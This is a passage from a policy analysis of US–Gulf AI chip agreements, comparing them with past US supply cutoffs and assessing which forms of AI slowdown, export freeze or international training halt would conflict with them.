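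The U.S. Senate's *The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980) records the hearings at which Christopher defended the decision. He said that refusing to ship the fuel would "cast a long shadow" over relations with India just after the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, and that the Soviets might replace the United States as India's supplier. The State Department added that other countries might see the United States as an unreliable supplier and start making their own fuel.

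His critics thought giving in would be worse. Henry Rowen of Stanford University pointed out that the used fuel at Tarapur contained more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium. He said India was treating the fuel as a hostage because it claimed the right to do as it liked with the fuel if deliveries stopped. Senator Abraham Ribicoff asked why other countries should not expect exemptions if India got one at the law's first test.

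Christopher and Ribicoff both wanted to protect American credibility, Christopher on supply promises and Ribicoff on the new safety rule. A government that slowed AI would face the same conflict. It could exempt the Gulf states to keep its supply promises, but every other buyer would then ask for an exemption, and granting them all might undo the slowdown.

Congress nearly blocked the fuel sale. The foreign affairs committees of both chambers voted against it in September, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in India*, and Carter telephoned half a dozen senators to save it, according to ThePrint. The House voted to block the sale, but the Senate let it through by 48 votes to 46, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode. To win the Senate's approval, the administration had promised senators that it would hold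 back the second shipment until the plant needed it. The first shipment arrived soon after the vote, but the second never arrived.

### India's complaint and the French solution

P. V. Narasimha Rao, India's foreign minister, told parliament that a US law passed in 1978 could not change an agreement made in 1963 (Rajya Sabha, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 1982). His argument was strong under international law, since a state generally cannot use its own legislation to excuse breaking an agreement. But American officials had to follow the later statute, so India could be right under international law and still not receive the fuel.

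The United States could counter by pointing to India's own conduct. India maintained that it could use the plutonium however it liked once the agreement expired in 1993. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* (1984) argues that taking this position already breached the agreement.

Indian newspapers quickly said that the United States had broken its word. One editorial, the Girilal Jain Archive's *Breach of an agreement*, conceded that it had not formally broken the deal but argued that it had done so in substance. The Indian government was more cautious. Rao told parliament in April 1981 that the delays were so long that they "almost amount to default", according to the Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981). American negotiators had just told India to expect no more fuel and had suggested an amicable end to the agreement,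 but Rao still would not say the agreement was over.

He said that the agreement contained terms India wanted to keep until 1993, and that breaking it unilaterally would have consequences he preferred to avoid. Muskie (1980), in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Muskie to President Carter*, reported that Indira Gandhi, the prime minister, also thought it very important to keep the agreement in force. Opposition members were less patient, and one called it childish to insist on a contract that the other side had plainly said it would not honor.

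In July 1982 the Reagan administration proposed that France supply the fuel under the terms of the 1963 agreement. India accepted, then refused a French request for safeguards that would continue after 1993. The United States and India amended their agreement that November through an exchange of notes, published in the United Nations' *Agreement for co-operation between the Government of the United States of America*. French fuel arrived in May 1983. India was buying French fighter aircraft at the time, and *Indo-French Ties*, an Indian editorial in the Girilal Jain Archive, said it was hard to believe that France had dropped its objections without other considerations in mind.

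### What Tarapur cost

The immediate harm was to India, whose plant ran below capacity while it waited for fuel. One member of parliament put the level at 40 to 50 percent in 1982. Most of the consequences that Christopher had feared did not occur. The Soviet Union did not take over the contract, and India kept the plant under international inspection even after the agreement expired. But the United States found a substitute supplier before India gave up waiting, so the case cannot show what India would have done with no fuel at all.

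Relations recovered quickly. By July 1982 Gandhi wanted to depend less on Moscow, and *US, India mend diplomatic fences; Mrs. Gandhi seeks to change pro-Soviet image*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported a general thaw. A year later Secretary of State George Shultz promised India safety parts for the reactors if nobody else would sell them, according to the Monitor's *Shultz pledges India parts for A-unit if it needs them* (1983). Nine senators responded with *Senate Resolution 198* (1983), which stressed India's refusal to join the non-proliferation treaty.

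Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993) reported that France stopped supplying India when the agreement ran out. American nuclear trade with India stayed largely closed for another fifteen years. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* explains that Congress had to pass a special law in 2006 before a new agreement could take effect in 2008. The 1978 law and India's weapons program were the main causes of that long closure, so not all of it can be blamed on the broken promise.

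India's negotiating demands are better evidence of the consequences of going back on the promise. They show that a partner that has been cut off may return but ask for more. In the new agreement, India obtained American support for a fuel stockpile that would last through an interruption, and a plan to call in France, Russia and Britain if supplies failed. President Bush told Congress that these assurances were political and not legally binding. Indian commentators noticed this, and *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (2010) recalls that the earlier cutoff left Tarapur "high and dry" and warns that Washington had again kept the legal right to stop supplies.

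### Bombs for Saudi Arabia, 2021–24

In February 2021 President Biden ended American support for offensive operations in the war in Yemen, including related arms sales. His administration stopped two sales of precision-guided bombs to Saudi Arabia worth about $750 million. Saudi air strikes had killed many Yemeni civilians, and Biden had promised during his campaign to take a harder line on Saudi Arabia.

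The legal promise was weak. American companies need a revocable licence to export such weapons directly. In government-to-government sales, the standard terms let Washington cancel before delivery if the national interest requires it. Saudi Arabia therefore could not easily claim a breach.

Saudi Arabia hardly complained in public. It welcomed Biden's pledge to help defend it, and the United States kept approving sales of weapons that it classed as defensive, including more than $3 billion of Patriot missiles in 2022. But the kingdom also sought weapons from other countries. It signed a contract for Turkish drones in 2023, which Turkey described as its largest defense export ever, and tried to buy more Eurofighter Typhoons from Europe. American companies still supplied about three-quarters of Saudi arms imports in 2020–24, partly because of orders placed before the pause.

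The US pause in supplying bombs to Saudi Arabia probably played only a small part in the OPEC+ production cut of October 2022. The Saudis gave economic reasons for the cut, and if it was retaliation, it could also have been for Biden calling the kingdom a pariah over the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi.

The administration lifted the pause in August 2024. A truce had largely held in Yemen since April 2022, Saudi air strikes had stopped, and American officials said the kingdom had kept its side of the arrangement. Nine months later the two governments announced an arms package that the White House valued at nearly $142 billion. Judging by that figure, the pause seems to have done little lasting commercial damage, even if much of the package never becomes firm orders.

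### F-35s for the UAE

The first Trump administration agreed in 2020 to sell the UAE up to 50 F-35s, armed drones and munitions in a package worth about $23 billion. The offer followed the UAE's decision to establish relations with Israel, and many Emiratis saw the aircraft as part of their reward. The UAE signed letters for the jets and drones on 20 January 2021, hours before Biden took office.

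Biden said after a review that the jet sale would go ahead, but the United States and the UAE could not agree on the conditions. Washington wanted Huawei equipment removed from the Emirati mobile network because it feared that China could use the network to collect information about the aircraft. It also wanted to preserve Israel's military advantage and limit how the UAE could use the jets. The UAE suspended the talks in December 2021, and an Emirati official cited technical requirements, operational restrictions and a cost-benefit analysis.

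The United States asked for more than the UAE would give, so strictly speaking it was the UAE that withdrew. The UAE explained its decision in restrained terms, and its embassy in Washington said that talks might reopen. Days earlier, the UAE had ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France. Its air force said these would replace older French jets and were no substitute for the F-35, which is harder for radar to detect.

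Military cooperation barely suffered. When Yemen's Houthi movement fired missiles at Abu Dhabi in January 2022, American forces helped intercept them, and F-22 fighters arrived within weeks. In September 2024, the United States named the UAE a Major Defense Partner. The sale does not appear to have been revived, and an Emirati official said that same month that the UAE did not expect to resume talks.

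The UAE later let G42 drop Huawei to get American chips, although it had refused to remove Huawei from its phone network to get the jets. Replacing one company's servers is cheaper than rebuilding a national network, but the difference also suggests that Abu Dhabi wanted the chips more than the jets, so it would presumably be angrier to lose them.

### What made the ruptures better or worse

| | Indian reactor fuel | Saudi bombs | Emirati F-35s |
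|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding 30-year agreement | Sales that Washington could suspend | Signed letters, but conditions unsettled |
| Reason | New law on nuclear inspections | Air war in Yemen | Huawei, Israel's advantage, limits on use |
| Partner's words | Delays that "almost amount to default" | Little public complaint | Too many restrictions for the benefit |
| Partner's acts | Kept the agreement, accepted another supplier | Bought Turkish drones, sought European jets | Suspended talks, ordered French jets |
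| How long it lasted | Open dispute of about four years, nuclear trade limited until 2008 | Three and a half years | Sale still stalled, defense ties barely interrupted |
| Replacement | France | Turkey, in part | France, in part |

Three cases cannot establish a rule, and in all of them the partner badly needed the United States for other things. They do suggest that a promise's legal force matters less than one might expect. India's binding agreement did not stop Congress, though it let India clearly accuse the United States of breaking it and gave Carter a reason to delay.

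A supply cutoff does more harm when it disables something the partner is already using. India had promised to use only American fuel in its reactors, so they had to run at lower output during the dispute. Losing the promised aircraft did less harm to the UAE, which had not yet started using them.

It also helps if the partner can do something to end the dispute. After Saudi Arabia stopped bombing, the United States made the bombs available again. To end its dispute, India would have had to open its whole nuclear program to inspectors while the nuclear powers kept theirs closed. Indian writers objected to this double standard at least as strongly as to the missing uranium. A March 1980 Times of India article, reprinted by the U.S. Senate, accused Washington of favoring the nuclear "haves" over the "have-nots".

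### Where chips are different

Reactors use up their fuel, but chips keep working, so for the first few years a chip cutoff would be milder than Tarapur.

Cutting off chips would be harsher in another respect, because no other supplier could take over as France did with India's nuclear fuel in 1982. Huawei makes too few chips, and Washington would not want another supplier to step in. In 1982 Washington had no objection to India having the fuel, but American law prevented the United States from sending it, so another country had to. If the United States withheld chips to reduce AI training worldwide, arranging for another country to provide them would defeat the purpose. It would have to compensate the Gulf states with something else.

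A general slowdown would also differ from all three cases because the United States would not be accusing its partner of anything. That should make it less insulting than a demand to open nuclear plants or remove Huawei equipment. But the Gulf states would also have no concession to offer in exchange for their chips, since the danger would come from the technology rather than their conduct.

India's complaint about double standards would apply most directly here. If Washington stopped supplying chips to Abu Dhabi while American companies kept building data centers in Texas, Emirati officials could say that the United States was using safety as an excuse to keep the technology for itself, and they could quote Trump's remarks about keeping the most advanced AI technology for the United States. The accusation would be much harder to sustain if the same limits applied in Texas, although American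 companies would then have a grievance of their own.

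## Which kinds of AI slowdown would conflict with the agreements?

A freeze on chip exports would contradict what the United States has told both Gulf governments to expect. Limits on training AI models would conflict much less, because the agreements are about supplying chips and data centers, and most Gulf plans involve running models more than creating them. Withdrawing a single model would hardly affect the agreements. A Gulf state that had joined an international halt could not easily call it a broken promise.

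### The lock-in argument

The worry that these agreements could keep Washington from slowing AI down rests on four premises:

1. The United States has promised the Gulf states compute.
2. A slowdown would reduce the supply of that compute or what the Gulf states could do with it.
3. The Gulf governments would see this as a broken promise.
4. Fear of their reaction would deter Washington from slowing AI down.

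Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form. A Just Security article comes closest. It predicts that the July 2026 export rule will increase the UAE's influence over future American AI policy, but it is mainly about Chinese access to chips and the risks of building in a war zone. *America Makes AI Chip Diffusion Deal with UAE and KSA* takes seriously the possibility that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone. It then sets that danger aside and considers only whether the deals help the United States compete with China.

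The first premise is only partly true, because the published promises are vague and probably nonbinding. The second and third depend on what kind of slowdown the US government chooses. The fourth could fail even if the others hold, because a president might care less about Abu Dhabi's objections than about Nvidia's or about the danger. The table applies the argument to five kinds of slowdown.

| Slowdown | Undertaking it touches | What the Gulf would lose | Washington's best justification | Conflict |
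|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on frontier training inside the United States | None directly | Earlier access to better models, some of the value of its AI shares | American companies bear the limit first | Very low |
| Limit on training with US chips anywhere | The UAE text on "deeper technology cooperation", loosely | The chance to train leading models of its own | The same limit applies in America | Low, but higher if American companies are exempt |
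| Freeze on new chip exports | American statements on Emirati chip access, the Saudi text on semiconductor supply | Most of its planned expansion | American buyers get no new chips either | High |
| Withdrawal of one model | Possibly the White House's offer to Saudi Arabia of "world-leading American systems" | One product, while older ones keep working | A specific danger in that model | Low if brief |
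| International halt that the Gulf states join | All of them, with Gulf consent | Large training runs, much of the expansion, some secrecy | The Gulf states agreed to it | Low |

### Limits on training

Developers use AI chips mainly to train models, which means creating or improving them, and to answer users' requests with finished models, which is called inference or serving. "Frontier" training produces the most capable models of the day.

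If Congress banned frontier training inside the United States, it would break no published commitment to either Gulf state, because Washington has not promised them that American companies will keep training new models there. The Gulf states would have to wait longer for better models, and MGX's shares in American AI companies would probably lose value. The UAE could also complain that it had paid for American data centers and that Congress had then banned one of their most valuable uses. But foreign investors face that risk with any new regulation, and American investors would lose money too.

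The Gulf might even gain from such a ban, because companies might want to train in Abu Dhabi instead. People worried about China would have a stronger objection to a purely American limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause.

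Washington could stop work from moving to the Gulf by limiting frontier training on American chips everywhere. Gulf companies would keep their chips but could no longer use them to train leading models. Gulf officials wanted that option in 2025, according to Just Security. Since then, most new deals in the region have applied existing technology, and Saudi officials had begun to emphasize applications over training even before the war with Iran. The chips Humain bought from two American suppliers, Qualcomm and Groq, are designed to run finished models rather than train them, according to Silicon Canals. For now, the limit would therefore affect the Gulf's plans more than its existing business.

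Such a limit would be easiest to defend if it also applied in America, because exempting American companies would invite the accusation of double standards that India made over nuclear fuel.

BIS has a clearer legal route to limiting training on future chips than on those already delivered. It could write a training limit into each new Saudi licence and make the same limit a condition of staying on the Emirati approved-entity list. For delivered chips, it might rely on its definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change in the use of controlled goods. BIS could argue that switching a cluster from serving models to banned training is such a change and needs permission. That argument would be new, and enforcing the limit against a foreign owner would still require the owner's cooperation or a threat to withhold more chips.

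### A 200-megawatt site under a training freeze

A rule could stop new frontier training runs but let companies serve their existing models. An American company rents all of the first 200 MW at the Abu Dhabi campus, which can power about 100,000 GB300 chips. In this example, the company uses 70 percent of those chips for serving and 30 percent for training.

When the rule takes effect, the 70,000 serving chips keep running as before. The company has to stop using the other 30,000, which draw about 60 MW, for frontier training. It can use them to serve more customers or to train smaller models that the rule allows. If it can't find enough of that work, they sit idle. The contract terms aren't public. G42, which likely owns the chips, would still collect the full rent if the contract charges for reserved capacity, but it could lose money if the rent depends on use.

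The effect on the next phase would be larger. A company that can't train new models needs fewer chips, so it might delay renting the other 800 MW of Stargate UAE. It might still rent the space if demand for existing models keeps growing. In either case, the United States would still be permitting the exports, and any shortfall would come from the tenant's business decision. Emirati officials could fairly say that American policy had caused the shortfall, but they would struggle to find a US commitment to provide a tenant.

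The assumed split matters a great deal, because a site built only for training would lose nearly all of its work. The newsletter In & Out AI infers from the Commerce Department's announcement that the campus is for inference, since the announcement emphasizes quick service to nearby users. That reading is reasonable, because distance from users slows answers but hardly affects training. Tenants could still train models there, since nothing in the announcement prevents it.

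A serving-only rule would also need close monitoring, as some arithmetic shows. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips, running at half their theoretical speed, would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations. Epoch AI expects the first 200 MW to equal 253,000 H100s, about 15,800 times as many. At the same efficiency, the site could therefore do the following:

| Training run | Whole site | The 30 percent used for training |
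|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose | 66 minutes | 3.7 hours |
| 10^26 operations, the scale of the largest models in early 2025 | 4.6 days | 15 days |

An inspector who came once a month could miss a banned training run. Records of power use might not reveal one either, because serving millions of customers also keeps the chips busy. One common training method is even harder to distinguish from serving customers, because the model first generates large numbers of answers, as it does for customers, and then learns from the best ones. The rule would also have to specify how much a company may update an old model before it counts as a new one.

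An American tenant would have strong reasons to comply, because it could face penalties in the United States. If G42 ran a cluster for itself, the US government would depend on records that G42 provides voluntarily.

### A freeze on new chips

Stopping exports of advanced AI chips would conflict most directly with the agreements. The State Department reaffirmed "continued UAE access" to American chips in March 2026, and the Saudi partnership covers the supply of advanced semiconductors. BIS went further in July, when it described licence-free access in the Federal Register as "consistent with" the May 2025 framework. It also justified the change by citing the UAE's military partnership and its commitment to effective export controls. If Washington froze exports for safety reasons, those justifications would still be true, and Emirati officials could quote them.

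BIS added that the supply to the UAE would come "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout". That phrase would help Washington if chips were scarce and American data centers needed them first. In a slowdown, it would only raise the question of whether American data centers were still expanding.

A freeze would probably block a larger share of Saudi Arabia's plans than of the UAE's, even though the UAE can cite stronger American statements. Humain's published authorization covers only about 70 MW of the 3 GW it wants by 2030, while selected Emirati recipients can already import as many chips as they like.

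Washington could defend a worldwide freeze on chips as easier to check than a limit on training, because a government can count chips at the factory or the border, while checking a training limit requires knowing what happens inside a data center. A government that doubted it could monitor training abroad might sincerely think that stopping the chips was the only reliable method.

Partners have already seen US policy change several times. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that inconsistent policies under Biden and Trump have left supply-chain partners deeply uncertain about their decisions. Another reversal would therefore surprise Gulf officials less, but it would also strengthen the case for finding other suppliers. The article also gives reasons to doubt that chips will be a permanent chokepoint, partly because high demand encourages smuggling.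 A freeze would make smuggling even more profitable.

Washington could reduce the conflict by slowing deliveries instead of stopping them. No published text commits the US to a quantity or a date, so a cap of 50,000 chips a year, for example, would not contradict the wording. That is a tenth of the number in the reported draft. The UAE would be disappointed, but it put up with the long wait for its first chips.

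### The two models Washington withdrew in June 2026

The United States has already cut foreign customers off from advanced AI once, although it did not intend a general slowdown. On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone.

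Anthropic had released Fable widely that same week, and the order did not explain the security concern, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* (Bracy) summarizes press reports that officials feared a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safety controls, that Amazon had reported to them. A White House official called the export controls a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate. Another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). Anthropic replied that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new models across the industry.

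The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a security review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day (Xinhua, 2026, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*).

Close allies got no better treatment than other countries. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) lists Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan among the countries affected. Britain and the European Union lobbied for exemptions, according to Chandler's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (2026). Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had lost a model they were testing. Bruno Retailleau,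 a French presidential candidate, said a nation that relies on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight".

These politicians mostly concluded that their countries should depend less on the United States. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, describes calls for "sovereign AI", meaning models, data and computing power under a country's own control. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool compute with countries such as Canada and Singapore. Whitford, Patel and Newman (2026), in *US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down*, found the same debate in India. It's difficult to say how much the withdrawal changed, because the European Commission had already published its plan for technological independence nine days before the order.

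No Emirati or Saudi official seems to have criticized the order in public. The UAE technology site tbreak advised local developers to go back to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that still worked, and expected little disruption for most businesses. Concern about dependence did appear in the Emirati press in September, when Haefner (2026), in *AI’s biggest risk is becoming a geopolitical dependency*, warned that too many executives choose AI models without asking who controls them. On 10 July, less than two weeks after the restrictions ended, the UAE obtained the licence-free chip supply it had lobbied for. The withdrawal evidently did not deter it from using American technology, and the talks over that supply gave its officials a good reason not to complain.

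The June withdrawal counts against the fourth premise of the lock-in argument, since fear of angering friendly governments did not stop Washington from acting. This evidence is limited because the restrictions lasted less than three weeks, and David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said Anthropic should be able to resolve the problem easily. Washington had also made no prominent promise to supply those models. The closest thing in the Gulf agreements is the White House's statement that a memorandum gives Saudi Arabia access to "world-leading American systems", and it is unclear whether "systems" includes models.

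The choice of law probably made the reaction worse. Export controls are rules about foreigners, so allies saw the order as aimed at them, even though American customers lost the models too. A safety law that withdrew a dangerous model from everyone would have had the same practical effect and caused less offence. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set by statute. An export order may also be legally weaker. A specialist quoted by The Stack doubted that the 2018 export control statute covers a model like Fable.

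### Could the agreements help Washington slow AI abroad?

Contrary to the lock-in argument, the Gulf deals could make a slowdown easier by giving Washington influence over data centers that it would otherwise lack. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* describes a chance to align Gulf technology with American goals, and War on the Rocks calls leverage the real reason to build there. Both focus on competition with China, but Washington could use the same leverage to restrain AI development.

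The case is strong where American companies run the computers. If Congress limited frontier training by American companies wherever they operate, Microsoft and OpenAI would have to comply in Abu Dhabi as well as in Texas. BIS could also make a training limit a condition of every new licence for Humain, and ask G42 for the same limit in return for extending its approval in April 2027. The data G42 already shares on its clusters might help American officials detect a banned training run.

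Both Gulf companies would have a good reason to accept giving up frontier training, because they want many more chips and have no comparable supplier. They would lose less by giving it up than by giving up growth. An independent Emirati industry with its own chips would not have this reason to comply with US demands.

The United States has this leverage only while it keeps supplying chips, so a US government that wanted to slow AI abroad would do better to start with limits on training and freeze chip supplies only if necessary.

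The US government has also already given up some of its leverage. According to Just Security, the July rule has left it with "less visibility, legal authority, and freedom of maneuver in the Gulf". The earlier licences could have included a limit on training as a condition, but the listed Emirati recipients no longer need licences. BIS could impose new conditions, but that would mean taking something away from the UAE, which is harder than attaching conditions to a first approval.

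The agreements also probably did not create the leverage. The Gulf states depended on American chips before May 2025, and Washington could have set conditions then without delivering anything. Each delivery makes the recipient a little less dependent for the next few years, because delivered chips keep running after exports stop. Supporters can rightly reply that a customer who has built around American technology will want to keep it, but this gives Washington influence over later purchases and little control over chips already delivered.

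Work that stopped in the United States could also move to the Gulf. Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE, at its full gigawatt, to have the computing power of about 2 million H100s. On the assumptions used above, the site could complete a 10^26-operation run in about 14 hours. A law that covered only data centers inside the United States would not prevent such a run there.

Moving AI work to the UAE to escape an American rule would be slow if it required new data centers. Just Security reports that before the war, the UAE took about 22 months on average to connect a 100 MW data center, only slightly less than the United States. Companies could move work quickly only to finished clusters with spare capacity. They would also need engineers, and one workforce report estimated that only about 15 percent of the UAE's AI specialists were educated there, so most of the workforce comes from abroad and could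 leave. These obstacles would matter less to a company that already trained models in Abu Dhabi.

Legal control over the sites might help. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* mentions proposals for "data embassies", which would put data stored in Gulf data centers under American jurisdiction. It is unclear whether the governments have adopted the idea. American jurisdiction over the data would not automatically cover how G42 uses its processors, so an agreement would have to mention training explicitly.

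The US government would have the least influence over chips that Emirati government agencies run themselves, because the agencies' permission to import chips does not expire and no American operator is there to restrain the agencies.

### Gulf data centers under an international halt

An international halt would require far more from the Gulf states than an American training limit would. The most detailed proposal is a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, AI governance researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organization that opposes building superintelligence until developers can make it safe. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China but acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

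The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the amount used to train the largest models in early 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, while smaller runs would need no approval. The draft would also ban further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23 operations.

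Every member country, including any Gulf state that joined, would also accept these duties for the chips on its territory:

- It would have to place any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared, monitored facility within 120 days. Seven GB300s would exceed that limit.
- It would give the coalition a register of those chips, with their locations and serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days.
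- It would give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and wait for approval.
- It would accept continuous checks on how the facilities use their chips, possibly by inspectors, cameras or power measurements.
- It would have to switch the chips off if the coalition could not confirm that they were doing only permitted work.

The Abu Dhabi campus could survive under these terms, because large data centers could stay where they are, in private hands, and keep running old models. Members could normally still sell each other chips. But the coalition's governing council could limit world production of AI chips to the number needed for replacements and "modest expansion for approved applications". Filling the 5 GW campus would take 2.5 million chips, which is probably too many to count as a modest expansion.

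The draft would reverse part of the current arrangement by bringing Chinese inspectors into Emirati data centers to approve training. American officials have spent years trying to keep China away from those data centers. The draft allows inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, which might reassure American tenants. Abu Dhabi could find the inspections easier to accept than Washington would, since the UAE has tried to stay on good terms with both the US and China.

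If the UAE and Saudi Arabia joined, their consent would largely answer the charge that the US had broken a promise. They could still feel that the two great powers had pressured them into joining, and might ask for compensation, such as guaranteed access to existing models. If they refused, the conflict with the 2025 agreements would be as severe as under an export freeze. Under the draft, members would refuse nearly all chip sales to non-members, and only members would have the right to own or operate potentially dangerous AI hardware. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could also stop non-members from renting chips over the internet.

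Data centers in the Gulf add to the hardware such a coalition would have to monitor. The Council on Foreign Relations called the 2025 deals the most significant spread of AI capabilities beyond the United States and China so far. Scher and colleagues warn that monitoring gets harder as hardware spreads, but think intelligence agencies could easily find sites with more than 100,000 H100s. The first phase in Abu Dhabi is more than twice that size, and satellites already photograph it. Smaller clusters that Emirati agencies bought without licences would be harder to find.

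The same hardware would give the UAE more influence over the terms. The governing council would begin with only the United States and China, but Scher and colleagues expect it might admit other countries with "specific leverage over AI development". With a gigawatt of American chips installed, the UAE could ask for a seat, which would come with a veto.
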